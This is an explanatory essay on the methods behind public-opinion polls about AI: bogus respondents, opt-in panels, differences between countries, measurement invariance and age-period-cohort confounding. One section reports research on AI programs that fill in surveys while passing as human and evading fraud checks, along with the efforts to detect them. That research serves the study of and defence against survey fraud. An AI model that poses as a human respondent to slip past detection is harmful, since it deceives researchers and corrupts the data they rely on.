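Bogus respondents also create false links between answers. Suppose that losing a job to AI and using a chatbot companion are unrelated, and that each is true of 1% of people. Suppose also that 5% of a sample are bogus respondents who say yes to each question 80% of the time. Among respondents who report losing a job to AI, 65% will also report using a chatbot companion, compared with 2% of everyone else. An analyst could easily conclude that the job loss led to the chatbot use.

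### The Axios youth poll

In August 2026 Axios published a Generation Lab poll of 1,075 people aged 18 to 34. *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026) led with the finding that 27% believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because an employer replaced them with AI. This figure combines 3% who said it had happened to them and 24% who said it had happened to someone they knew.

The article calls the sample representative but does not say how people joined it. Generation Lab's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells panel members that they should have seen an advertisement from one of its recruitment accounts and that they can earn up to $5 or more per survey, so the panel is opt-in. An older page, Generation Lab's *Truths and trends of America's youth*, describes a different method, in which the firm approached colleges in random order and obtained lists of their students. But those lists can't supply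 the 244 people in the August poll who had a high school degree or less, so the advertisements are the likelier source for at least part of the sample.

The published margin of error is ±3.01 points, almost exactly what the formula gives for an unweighted random sample of 1,075, so it makes no allowance for weighting or false answers. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, calls any margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample misleading (quoted in Gary Langer, *Opt-in Online Research*, 2026).

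The 3% is about 32 people. If 4% of the sample were bogus, the bottom of the range that Kennedy and colleagues found, that would be 43 respondents. If three quarters of them chose that answer, they would account for all 32. The true figure could be 3%, 1% or close to zero, and the published results are not enough to tell which.

The poll does not look badly contaminated, however. In Pew's submarine test, 12% of under-30s claimed an impossible qualification, four times the share in this poll who said they had lost a job. The poll's question may have drawn fewer false claims because it seems to have offered several answers instead of a yes or no. Bogus respondents tend to approve of things, but two thirds of this sample disapproved of Trump.

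The 27% is less sensitive to bogus respondents. If 4% of the sample were bogus and all of them chose one of the two job-loss answers, the figure among genuine respondents would be 24%. If 10% were bogus, it would be 19%. But this figure measures how many people have heard of a case, and dozens of friends can know about the same layoff. Talev notes that research suggests the actual share of jobs lost to AI is smaller. The evidence that young people worry about the effect of AI on jobs doesn't depend on this poll, since McClain and Park found the same worry in Pew's random sample.

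A pattern in another Generation Lab survey deserves more suspicion. Voters of Tomorrow's *Protect Democracy United* (2026) covers 2,027 people aged 18 to 29 and reports that Hispanic respondents were more politically active than others. They were 8 points more likely to have posted about politics online (35% against 27%), contacted a representative (20% against 12%) and signed a petition (38% against 30%). Genuine activism could explain this, especially as 87% of the Hispanic respondents thought that immigration enforcement went too far. But the same gaps could also appear if about one in ten of the self-described Hispanic respondents said yes to everything and the rest answered like everyone else. A question about submarines would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

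### AI programs that answer as people

The bogus respondents in Pew's studies were detectable because they answered carelessly, but AI programs can answer carefully. In November 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, described in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* an AI program that could complete surveys as if it were a person. According to the abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human. Westwood calls the threat potentially existential for online surveys.

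Westwood showed that this can be done, but not that it happens. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that critics treat three problems as one: people who use a chatbot to write some of their answers, programs that fill in a survey when a person gives them the link, and programs that run their own panel accounts without human help. They accept that Westwood demonstrated the second, but say nobody has shown a program lasting long in a working panel, where firms track accounts over time. They also complain that Westwood withheld the code. The journal rejected their letter, and two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific, a company that supplies survey respondents.

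Prolific also funded the main attempt to measure the problem in the field. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the researchers ran a detection tool on about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies and flagged fewer than 1% as probably not human. At a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, they flagged about 16% of 400 responses. The flagged answers were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension. They probably came from older automated scripts, because the chatbots that the researchers tested did better than humans on nearly every measure.

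In trials, the tool made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. By the exact method described earlier, it could still wrongly flag up to about 3% of people, so the "fewer than 1%" could all be false alarms. Missing AI responses is a more worrying error. The trials covered five AI systems, and nobody knows how the tool would do against a program designed to stay hidden. The participants also had good records on their platforms, so they are probably more honest than the average volunteer. Westwood declined to join the study and objected that outsiders can't check the tool, much as Rothschild and colleagues object that outsiders can't check Westwood's program.

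For now, humans seem to commit most of the fraud. A researcher explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* that some responses that look automated come from people abroad with limited English who take surveys for a living. But Andrew Gordon, who led the Prolific study, told Retraction Watch that the situation is changing too quickly to predict even a couple of months ahead.

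If many AI programs do start taking surveys, they will probably distort results most for the same subgroups, because whoever runs them will have the same reason to claim scarce identities. The errors would be harder to spot, since a program that answers sensibly would avoid implausible claims such as having visited the Space Station. Random recruitment protects against this mainly by removing the profit. Kennedy estimates that someone with five fake accounts on opt-in panels, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 each, could earn $30,000 a month. A member of Pew's panel has one account, takes fewer than two surveys a month and could make about $22.

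## Comparing countries

In an international survey, each country is a subgroup with its own sample, and the samples can differ in kind as well as in size. An online panel can reach most of the population in Sweden but leaves out a large part of it in India. Results on attitudes to AI in India differ widely across three recent surveys, for reasons that apply to most comparisons between countries.

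### Three answers from India

The polling company Ipsos runs the Ipsos AI Monitor, a yearly online survey that covered 23,532 adults in 32 countries in 2026. Ipsos' *71% Indians Say AI's Societal Benefits Outweigh Environmental Costs* (2026) reports that 79% of the Indian respondents said AI made them excited. Google's *From experimental to essential* (2026) reports that 69% of Indians were more excited about the possibilities of AI than concerned about the risks, based on a 21-country survey Ipsos ran for Google in late 2025. But Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2025) shows that only 16% of Indians were more excited than concerned when Pew surveyed 25 countries earlier in 2025.

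| | Ipsos AI Monitor | Google/Ipsos | Pew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | March–April 2026 | September–October 2025 | January–April 2025 |
| Indian sample | About 1,000 affluent, mostly urban adults | About 1,000 adults from online sources | National sample of adults |
| Mode | Online | Online | Face to face |
| Question | Whether AI products and services make you excited and, separately, nervous | More excited about AI's possibilities or more concerned about its risks | How the increased use of AI in daily life makes you feel |
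| Answers | Agree or disagree with each | Two, with no middle | Three, including "equally concerned and excited" |
| Result in India | 79% excited, 63% nervous | 69% more excited | 16% more excited, 19% more concerned, 39% equally, 26% no answer |

The Monitor has the narrowest sample. Ipsos (2026) describes it in one line at the end of its India report, as 1,000 online interviews "among NCCS A". NCCS is the Indian market research industry's classification of households by the main earner's education and the durable goods the household owns, and A is the top class. Suresh Ramalingam, who runs Ipsos in India, says in the press release that the views are those of people who are more urban and of a higher social class, but the release still has "71% Indians" in its headline.

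The sample for Google is broader. Ipsos (2026) drew it from its own panel, other firms' panels and "river" sampling, which invites people to take a survey while browsing the web. It then weighted the answers by sex, age, region and, where it had the figures, education. The weights can give rural Indians their proper share of the total, but the answers still come only from rural Indians who are online and take surveys.

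Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) correctly says that in no country was the largest share of people more excited than concerned. But the survey sorted people into three groups, and in 15 of the 25 countries the largest group was equally excited and concerned. In two countries, Israel (29% to 21%) and South Korea (22% to 16%), more people were mainly excited than mainly concerned.

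### How much each difference explains

Pew's 16% and Google's 69% differ by 53 points. Sampling error explains very little of this gap, since Ipsos gives an interval of ±5.3 points for each country.

The people who gave Pew no answer account for a small part of the gap between the two surveys' results for India. Google's figures for and against add up to about 100%, so hardly anyone in that survey lacked a view. In Pew's survey, 26% of Indians didn't answer, and leaving them out raises the share who are excited from 16% to 22%.

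The middle answer matters much more, as it did in the American surveys that Roser compared. The American results can be used to estimate how people who chose it in Pew's survey would have answered Google's question, because both surveys used randomly recruited panels in the United States, so the samples should be similar. Pew found that 10% of Americans were more excited and 38% were equally excited and concerned, while Google reports 33% more excited. For both results to hold, about 59% of the Americans in the middle must have leaned towards excitement once they had to choose.

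If Indians in the middle leaned the same way, 53% of those who answered Pew would have come out as more excited:

| Step | More excited, India | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pew's published figure | 16% | |
| Leave out people who gave no answer | 22% | +6 |
| Remove the middle answer, as in the US | 53% | +31 |
| Google/Ipsos figure | 69% | +16 |

The second step also includes the effect of the difference in wording, since "possibilities" sounds more inviting than "increased use". It assumes that Indians behave like Americans, which may be wrong. If the middle group split evenly, the result would be 48%, which leaves 21 points unexplained. But the question alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because that would require nine in ten of the Indians in the middle group to lean towards excitement.

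Most of the remaining gap of about 16 points comes from the sample. Google reports that 69% of people who use AI are excited about it, compared with 29% of people who don't. With that 40-point difference, every extra 10 points of AI users in a sample raise the excited share by 4 points. The sample would therefore account for all 16 points if, for example, 80% of the people in the online sample used AI and only 40% of the Indians who answered Pew did. That is quite possible, because at most 62% of those who answered Pew had heard of AI. The difference in excitement between users and non-users is an average over 21 countries, though, and might be smaller or larger in India.

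The effects of survey mode and sample are hard to separate. Someone talking to an interviewer can say "I don't know", while an online form usually asks for a choice, and people who are unsure about AI are less likely to be online. Surveys taken six months apart may also differ because opinion has changed.

The AI Monitor's 79% is even further from Pew's 16%, partly because people can agree that AI makes them excited without being more excited than nervous. In the Monitor's Indian sample, 79% agreed that AI makes them excited and 63% that it makes them nervous. These add up to 142%, so at least 42% must have agreed with both. Pew would probably have put many of them in its middle group. If everyone in that group counts as somewhat excited and somewhat concerned, then 74% of Pew's Indian respondents were excited and 78% were concerned, compared with 79% excited and 63% nervous in the Monitor.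 So the Monitor's affluent online sample is about as excited as Pew's national one, but less worried.

### People who have not heard of AI

In Pew's survey, 14% of Indian adults had heard or read a lot about AI, 32% a little and 35% nothing at all, while 19% gave no answer. Although only 46% reported having heard of AI, 74% answered the next question, about how its increased use made them feel. At least 28% of adults, more than a third of those who answered, therefore gave an opinion without having reported any knowledge of AI. They were relying mostly on the interviewer's description of AI as something designed to learn tasks that humans do, such as recognising speech or pictures.

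The pollster can keep these answers, which describe all adults but include opinions formed on the spot, or leave out people who are unaware of AI and describe only the rest. Gallup chose the second approach for its World Poll, a yearly survey that in 2026 asked about AI in more than 140 countries, in partnership with Microsoft. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho) describes how, in late 2025, local interviewers went through draft questions with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom and asked how they had understood them.

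An abstract definition of AI confused people more than it helped. Participants mostly took AI to mean chatbots, and some in South Africa called all of it "ChatGPT". Gallup's final definition lists common uses, such as writing text and making images, and names tools that people in each country know. Gallup first asks respondents whether they have heard of AI and skips the remaining questions for those who haven't. It still questions people who know of AI but don't use it, since many gave thoughtful answers in the trial. But Lau and Nugroho say Gallup will keep checking how well this group understands the questions before it draws firm conclusions.

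Gallup had also planned to ask whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future. Many participants refused to choose. One Indian woman called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". Others were calm about their own prospects but worried about young people's jobs. The final questionnaire instead asks separate yes/no questions about several feelings, including happiness, sadness and worry.

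### Why Gallup does not contradict Pew

The first large results came out in September 2026. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), a summary for Gallup, reports that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive feelings than negative ones in 34 of the 37. In 25 countries, most adults aware of AI expected it to improve their daily lives.

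Pew had found the reverse a year earlier, with more people concerned than excited in 23 of 25 countries. But the two organisations measured different things in different groups of people.

A majority of adults who have heard of AI can be a minority of all adults. In a country where 46% of adults have heard of AI, as in Pew's Indian sample, a 60% majority of that group would be 28% of all adults.

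Asking about positive and negative feelings separately can also give a different result from asking which is stronger. Across Pew's countries, a median of 34% were more concerned than excited, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were more excited than concerned. Someone who is more concerned than excited may still be somewhat excited, and would say yes to a positive feeling if asked about it separately. If half of the concerned group did so, and a quarter of the middle group did not call themselves worried, 75% would report positive feelings and about 66% would report worry. The half and the quarter are invented, but they show that one survey can find more concern than excitement, and another more positive feeling than worry, in the same public.

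Pew's next international survey, also of 37 countries, came out five days before Gallup's report. Its title, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), suggests a pessimistic public, but the question is about jobs. People can expect AI both to make daily life easier and to reduce employment, as participants in Gallup's trial interviews did.

### Are richer countries more worried?

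The surveys agree more on how countries differ than on the level of concern. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that, in Pew's 2026 survey, people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce jobs.

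An online survey can produce this pattern artificially, because its samples in poorer countries contain mostly wealthier and better educated people, who are likely to be keener on AI. Workplace use of AI shows how strong the effect can be. The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, over 80% of employees in India, China and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. The Nigerian respondents, for example, were disproportionately urban and highly educated. The report adds that figures for whole populations show the opposite pattern, with AI adoption rising strongly with income per person.

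The difference in attitudes is better supported, because it also appears in Pew's national samples. In 2025, 50% of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 24% of Nigerians and 19% of Indians. Excluding people who didn't answer raises the Nigerian and Indian figures only to 30% and 26%. But the Economics Observatory's *Who trusts AI*, which uses the same data, overstates the pattern by calling richer countries "consistently" more pessimistic. Brazil, at 48%, was almost as concerned as the United States, while Germany (29%), Japan (28%) and South Korea (16%) were much less so.

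Pew's survey mode also varies with national income, which weakens comparisons between countries. Pew telephoned people in 13 countries, nearly all of them rich, and interviewed face to face in ten, nearly all of them middle-income. Between 5% and 26% of people in the face-to-face countries gave no answer to the question about excitement and concern, compared with 1% to 6% in the telephone countries. In ten of the countries surveyed, including Greece and Brazil, adults aged 50 and over were also less likely to answer than those under 35. Greece has the widest age gap in the survey, with 59% of the older group mainly concerned and 18% of the younger. Missing answers could change that gap by a few points but could hardly account for it.

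### Rankings from samples of 500

The AI Monitor interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 15 countries and about 500 in each of the other 17. If all respondents had equal weight, the margins for a result near 50% would be ±3.1 points in the larger samples and ±4.4 in the smaller ones. With the design effect of 1.5 that Ipsos reports for the Google survey, the margin for a difference between two countries with 500 interviews each is ±7.6 points. Many countries next to each other in a ranking of 32 will differ by less than that, so their order is weak evidence of a real difference between them.

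Changes over time have the same problem, and reports tend to single out the largest. If opinion stayed the same in 30 countries from one year to the next, and each country had 500 interviews a year, the largest apparent rise would still be about 8 points on average, by luck alone. The AI Index reports that Malaysia had the largest increase, 9 points, in the share of people expecting AI to change their lives profoundly. Over 80% of Malaysians chose that answer, and sampling errors are smaller for percentages that high, so the rise is probably real, though probably smaller than 9 points.

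The age ranges also differ. Ipsos interviewed people aged 16 to 74 in most countries, 18 to 74 in others, and 18 and over in India. Few Indian respondents are likely to be over 74, but in Japan or Germany the upper limit excludes a large group that knows less about AI than younger adults.

### Global averages

Google says that 53% of people "globally" are more excited than concerned about AI. It surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries, and the overall figures weight every country equally, so Ireland counts as much as India. The simple average of the results for India (69%) and the United States (33%) is 51%. But India has nearly four times as many adults, and weighting the two results by adult population gives about 62%.

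The first number describes a typical country among those surveyed, and the second would mostly describe India, where the sample is least representative, so neither describes the world. Pew reports a median, the middle country's result when all 25 are lined up in order, which a single extreme result can't move much. The medians for different answers can come from different countries, so they need not add up to 100%. Pew's three add up to 92%.

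An average also changes when countries are added or dropped. The 2025 Monitor data in the AI Index cover 31 countries. In 2026 Switzerland was dropped, and Israel and New Zealand were added. According to a footnote in the Index, Ipsos supplied the 2025 results for China separately and may not have published them. Excitement in China is among the highest, and adding one country that scores 30 points above the average of 30 others raises the average by about 1 point. The Index reports that excitement worldwide fell by 1 point between 2024 and 2025, so the choice of countries could hide or double a change of that size.

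Google's survey covered 17 countries in its first year and 21 in the next two. If the four extra countries were 20 points above the rest, the average would have risen by almost 4 points even with no change in any country. Calculating the trend from only the countries that took part every year avoids this.

The question can change from year to year along with the countries surveyed. Ipsos reports that 66% of respondents had used an AI tool or application in the past year, up 18 points from the year before. Google reports that 62% had used a chatbot, up 14 points from 48%. The 18-point rise is the difference between 66% and 48%, so Ipsos appears to have compared a broad question in one year with a narrower one the year before.

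### Translation and habits of answering

A literal translation can change a question's meaning. In Spanish, *excitado* usually means sexually aroused, so a translator has to replace "excited" with something like *entusiasmado*, which is closer to "enthusiastic". "Concerned", "worried" and "nervous" differ in strength even in English, and other languages divide up the same feelings differently. Good practice is to have several people translate separately, settle the differences, and test the result on respondents, as Gallup did with its draft.

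The meaning of a result can shift without any translation. The two Ipsos documents on India both give a figure of 63%, but they describe it differently. The press release says that 63% admit they do not always verify AI output, while the India report says that 63% fully trust AI to deliver without needing verification, which is a much stronger claim. People who skip a check because they are busy fit only the first description.

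Even when a survey is perfectly translated, people in different countries use the answers differently. The habit of agreeing with any statement is more common in some countries than in others. Suppose that in each of two countries, half of the people feel excited about AI and half feel nervous. In the second country, 20% agree with every statement regardless of their feelings. There, 60% will say they are excited and 60% will say they are nervous, so the second country will look both more excited and more nervous than the first.

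One check is to compare agreement with opposing statements. In the Monitor's Indian sample, high agreement with both "excited" and "nervous" could come from a habit of agreeing or from mixed feelings. China and Indonesia had the highest excitement in 2025 but nervousness below 50%, so a habit of agreeing can't have put them at the top. Subtracting one figure from the other removes much of the effect, since people who agree with everything raise both. In the example, the difference is zero in both countries, as it should be.

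Another habit is to favour or avoid the ends of a scale. Comparing answers to several questions shows whether people are doing this or mean what they say. In Pew's survey, 71% of Indians had "a lot" of trust in their own country to regulate AI, compared with 7% of Japanese. Other answers suggest that habit doesn't fully explain this gap, since 39% of Japanese had no trust "at all" in China and only 24% of Indians had "a lot" of trust in the United States.

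Reporting only the total who trust their country "a lot" or "somewhat" reduces the problem, because it no longer matters which of those two answers people choose. Offering two opposed answers, as Google did, keeps the habit of agreeing from affecting the results, but it forces people with mixed views to pick a side.

### Testing whether a question measures the same thing

Measurement invariance is the condition that a question measures the same thing in the same way in each group. To test it, researchers need several questions about one attitude. A single question can't show whether a gap comes from the attitude or from the question. The usual method, multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, assumes that each answer arises like this:

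answer = starting point + strength × attitude + random error

The attitude is not directly visible, and the model infers it from how the answers to the different questions go together. The strength, or loading, says how closely a question follows the attitude. The starting point, or intercept, is the answer that a person with an average attitude would give. The test has three stages:

1. Fit the model with the same questions tied to the same attitude in every country, and let all the numbers differ. If the model fits badly somewhere, the questions don't belong together there and the test ends.
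2. Require each question to have the same strength in every country, and fit the model again. The fit always gets a little worse. A common rule is to accept the result if the comparative fit index, which runs from 0 to 1, falls by no more than 0.01. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether using AI goes with a positive attitude more in India than in the United States.
3. Require the starting points to be the same too, and apply the same rule. Only after this stage is it safe to compare averages between countries.

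The third stage works because a real gap in attitude affects every question, in proportion to its strength. A poor translation affects only one. Here are the differences between two imaginary countries on a ten-point scale:

| Question | Strength | If attitudes differ by 1 point | If only the first translation is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes me excited | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AI will improve my life | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
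| I want to use AI more | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A survey that asked only the first question would show the same 1-point gap in both cases. The test can still miss a bias that affects all the questions. A habit of agreeing would raise all three answers by similar amounts, and the model could count most of that increase as a more positive attitude. Including some negatively worded questions makes this error less likely.

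The third stage usually fails when researchers compare dozens of countries. They can let the starting points of one or two questions differ between countries and rely on the other questions, or use a technique called alignment to look for a solution in which most starting points are nearly equal.

In 2021 the psychologist Cornelia Sindermann and colleagues tested a five-question scale of attitudes to AI in German, Chinese and English. The questions cover fear of AI, trust in it, and whether it will benefit humankind, destroy it or cause many job losses. Two attitudes, acceptance and fear, explained the answers, with a similar structure in all three samples. This similarity is the first stage in justifying comparisons between countries. It supports using the scale in each language, but doesn't by itself justify saying that one country is more afraid than another. The samples also make such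 a comparison doubtful, since about 75% of the 461 German respondents were women, against 35% of the 413 Chinese ones, and the British sample had only 84 people.

The best-known figures can't be tested this way, because Pew and Google each use a single question to measure excitement against concern. The AI Monitor asks about a longer list of statements, so Ipsos could test those that measure the same attitude. The KPMG and Melbourne study reports that differences between countries remain after controlling for age and education. Those controls only partly address the objection that the samples differ between countries, because people of the same age and education can still differ in income or in whether they live in a city. They also don't show that the questions work the same way in every country.

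### Country results in the AI Index

Many readers see the Ipsos figures in the AI Index. One of the ten highlights that open its chapter on public opinion is that India "saw the sharpest rise in AI nervousness of any country surveyed", 14 points between 2024 and 2025. If the samples had about 1,000 people each year, as in 2026, with a design effect of 1.5, the margin of error on the change would be about ±5 points. Chance alone would then not explain the rise, although the largest of some 30 changes is likely to overstate the true change. A habit of agreeing with survey statements would not explain it either, because excitement would also have jumped, and it rose by only 2 points.

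The word "India" is the weaker part of the sentence. The chapter has no note on sampling for the Ipsos country results, even though it warns about the KPMG and Melbourne survey in both the text and a footnote. If Ipsos recruited in 2025 as it did in 2026, the highlight describes a change among affluent Indians who are online. They may have been reacting to AI at work, which few other Indians would have come across, or the mix of people on the panel may have changed. Either way, the change would reveal little about the country as a whole, where 35% of adults told Pew that same year that they had heard nothing about AI.

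Two other highlights need the same care. One says that the share of respondents who see more benefits than drawbacks rose "globally" from 55% to 59%, though Stanford HAI explains in the text that the set of countries has changed over time. Stanford HAI also gives the rise in nervousness as 2 points in one place and 3 in another. The difference could come from rounding or from averaging a different set of countries.

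The other says that the United States has the lowest trust in its own government to regulate AI "of any country surveyed", at 31%. In Pew's survey, which the same chapter cites, 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, and Japan, Italy, Brazil, Argentina and Greece all scored lower. Greece, the lowest at 22%, was not in the Ipsos survey, but the other four were, so the choice of countries can't explain the whole difference in ranking. The wording probably matters too, because Pew asked Americans how much they trusted the United States, one name on a list of countries and organisations, and people may judge their country more warmly than its government.

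## What a group difference can and cannot explain

A well-measured gap between two groups shows that their answers differ, but not why. Under-30s may expect more harm from AI because they are young, because of when they grew up, or because they differ from older adults in education, income or work. A crosstab can't separate these explanations, and no survey can separate some of them without an outside assumption.

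### Raw and adjusted gaps

The raw gap is the difference between two percentages in a crosstab. The adjusted gap is the difference that remains between people who are alike in other respects, such as education. The two diverge when the groups have a different makeup, which researchers call a composition effect. In this invented country, graduates worry less about AI than non-graduates do, and age makes no difference at all:

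| | Share with a degree | Graduates who expect harm | Non-graduates who expect harm | Everyone who expects harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 20% | 30% | 50% | 46% |
| 30 and over | 60% | 30% | 50% | 38% |
| Gap (points) | | 0 | 0 | 8 |

In the last column, young people are more worried overall, but young and older graduates are equally worried, as are young and older non-graduates. The gap exists because non-graduates are more worried and fewer young people have degrees. Its size is the 40-point difference in the share with degrees multiplied by the 20-point difference in worry between graduates and non-graduates, which gives 8 points.

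An analyst can adjust the gap by giving both age groups the same mix of education, say 40% graduates, and recalculating. Both groups are then at 42%, so the gap disappears. Researchers normally adjust for several traits at once with regression, which estimates how much each trait matters while the others stay fixed.

The adjusted gap can depend on which age group's education mix is used for the adjustment. Suppose young graduates in the same country were as worried as non-graduates, at 50%. The age gap would then be 20 points among graduates and zero among non-graduates. The adjusted gap would be 12 points if both age groups had the older group's education mix, but 4 if both had the younger group's. In a case like this, it is better to report the gaps for graduates and non-graduates separately.

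The multiplication can also be used to check real figures. In Pew's February 2026 survey, middle-income adults were 9 points more likely than upper-income adults to expect AI to harm society. Even if everyone under 30 were middle-income and everyone aged 65 and over were upper-income, income would account for only 9 points of the 13-point gap between the age groups. Income alone therefore can't explain the gap, unless it affects views much more within an age group than it does overall.

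Many reports don't let readers check whether one group difference explains another. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) reports that, in a European Commission survey of 18 member states, fear of losing jobs to AI was highest among younger, lower-income and less-educated people. These groups overlap, because many people in their early twenties earn little and are still studying. Age, income and education may each matter, or one of them may account for all three results.

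Restricting a survey to one kind of person can also remove a composition effect. Pew found that 66% of under-30s use chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over. But in a survey of more than 1,800 US white-collar workers by Seramount, a workplace advisory firm, 58% of those aged 29 and under used AI in their jobs, compared with 60% of baby boomers (Lin, 2026, *Only 18% of Gen Z workers want to build AI skills*). The questions differ, but much of the contrast between the surveys probably arises because Seramount's sample left out retired people and those whose jobs don't involve a computer, which made its baby boomers untypical of their age group.

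### What to hold constant

The gap between Asian Americans and other groups is the clearest example in Pew's survey of a difference that remains after adjustment. Gottfried and colleagues report that 30% of Asian adults expect AI to be positive for society, compared with 18% of Hispanic adults and 15% of both Black and White adults. According to a footnote, the pattern persists after accounting for gender, age, income and education. Asian Americans have higher incomes on average, and upper-income adults are more positive about AI. But only 23% of upper-income adults expect a positive impact, so even if every Asian adult had a high income, that alone would not produce 30%.

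The footnote does not give the size of the adjusted gap, so the four traits could account for none of the original gap or for more than half of it. Other explanations also remain possible, such as working in the technology industry or having moved from a country where people are keener on AI.

It is less clear whether an analyst should also hold awareness of AI constant. Among Asian adults, 68% have heard a lot about AI, compared with 48% of all adults, and people who have heard a lot are more positive. If Asian adults are more positive partly because they know more about AI, holding awareness constant would remove part of the difference the analyst wanted to explain.

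The same problem affects a result on gender. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In their regression, support for regulating AI rose with age, education and income, while gender made no significant difference. The regression also held constant how risky people thought AI was, so if women want more regulation because they see more risk, the gender coefficient would not include that effect. The result therefore doesn't show that men and women want the same amount of regulation.

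Whether to use the raw or the adjusted figure depends on the question. A minister who wants to know how many young voters fear for their jobs needs the raw figure, because the adjusted one estimates how young people would answer if they had older people's education. The adjusted figure is right for asking whether youth itself matters, such as when a government is deciding whether to aim retraining at the young or at people without degrees. Even then, it accounts only for the traits that the survey measured.

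### Age, generation and period

Even with education and income held constant, young adults' worry about AI could be an age effect or a cohort effect. If it is an age effect, it comes from their stage of life, and they will worry less as they settle into careers. A cohort effect would mean that their generation will stay worried as it ages. A period effect, such as that of ChatGPT's arrival, changes everyone's views at about the same time.

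In a single survey, everyone aged 25 was born in the same year or so, so age and generation are the same variable under two names. Repeating the survey helps less than one might expect. Suppose that surveys five years apart gave these invented results:

| Age | Expect harm, 2021 | Expect harm, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30% | 40% |
| 30 | 30% | 40% |
| 35 | 30% | 40% |

The table fits two accounts equally well. The more natural one is a period effect, in which events make people of all ages more worried by 2 points a year. In the other, events have no effect, but people become 2 points more worried with each year they age, and each birth year starts out 2 points more worried than the one before. The 25-year-olds of 2021 then reach 40% at age 30, and the new 25-year-olds, born five years later, start at 40%. If events calm down, concern should level off under the first account but keep rising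 under the second.

No amount of data of this kind can decide between them, because birth year always equals survey year minus age. If the answer depends on all three,

answer = a × age + b × survey year + c × birth year

then adding any number s to a and to c, and subtracting it from b, changes nothing, since s × age − s × year + s × (year − age) is zero. *Systematic simulation of age-period-cohort analysis* (2023) makes the same point about a more general model, and adds that only the straight-line trends are inseparable. The curved parts, such as a sudden jump, can be told apart.

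In Pew's series on excitement and concern, the share of people who were more concerned than excited jumped by 13 to 16 points in every age group between 2022 and 2023. People aged only a year in that time, and few moved into the next age group, so something must have affected people of all ages at once. The Ipsos AI Monitor also found a sudden change between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, which Ipsos attributes to ChatGPT.

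Arithmetic can also limit how much of a trend could come from new people entering an age group. From 2021 to 2026, the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 55%. In that time, five of the group's twelve birth years left and five new ones replaced them. If everyone who stayed had kept their 2021 views, about 89% of the newcomers would have to be more concerned than excited for the total to reach 55%. That is hardly plausible, so many people must have changed their minds. But they also grew five years older, so the series can't show whether events or ageing changed them.

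The fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64, from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, is even harder to explain by replacement. Three of the group's fifteen birth years changed. In 2023, the people about to leave were close in age to an older group in which 61% were concerned, and those about to enter came from a younger group in which 48% were. A 13-point difference in a fifth of the group accounts for less than 3 points of the 12-point fall.

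Researchers who want to separate age, period and cohort effects fully have to add an assumption. *Methodological insights in Bayesian Age-Period-Cohort analysis* (2025) describes a common one, that two neighbouring groups, such as the first and second age bands, have the same effect, and warns that the choice changes the estimates. *Blame it on my youth*, a study of attitudes to immigration, groups birth years into five-year bands, so that survey year and band no longer give a person's exact age. This makes it possible to compute estimates, but it adds no information about which explanation is true.

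The choice can determine the conclusion. According to *Time-to-event estimation of birth prevalence trends*, a critic showed that one analysis of autism diagnoses could as easily have reached the opposite result with the same method. Leaving out one of the three variables doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that variable has no effect.

In 2023 the Pew Research Center announced that it would compare generations only when it had data on each at the same stage of life, which usually takes decades. Pew first asked about excitement and concern over AI in 2021, so by its own rule its surveys can't yet show whether Generation Z (people born from 1997 onwards) feels differently about AI than Millennials did at the same age.

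### Bands and labels

Pew's announcement followed criticism of the labels themselves. Cohen, in *Open letter to the Pew Research Center on generation labels*, urged Pew on behalf of demographers and other social scientists to drop them, partly because the birth-year bands have arbitrary lengths, from 16 to 19 years. Surveys of AI attitudes add another problem, which is that "Gen Z" covers different people in different reports:

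| Survey, 2026 | Who counts as Gen Z |
|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Adults born from 1997 to 2008 |
| Seramount | White-collar workers aged 29 and under |
| Gallup, for the Walton Family Foundation and GSV | School pupils and young adults |
| Axios and Generation Lab | Adults aged 18 to 34, in the chart's text description |

The differences matter because opinion varies within a generation. Route Fifty's *Gen Z increasingly skeptical of — and angry about — artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that in Gallup's survey of 1,572 people, 74% of school pupils thought AI designed to complete tasks faster was likely to make learning more difficult, compared with 83% of adults in the same generation. In the Axios poll, respondents aged 30 to 34 are Millennials, and they make up nearly three in ten of the sample if ages are spread evenly. Talev correctly refers to "Gen Zers and young Millennials" in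 the article, but a reader who sees only the chart's description would not know that the sample includes Millennials.

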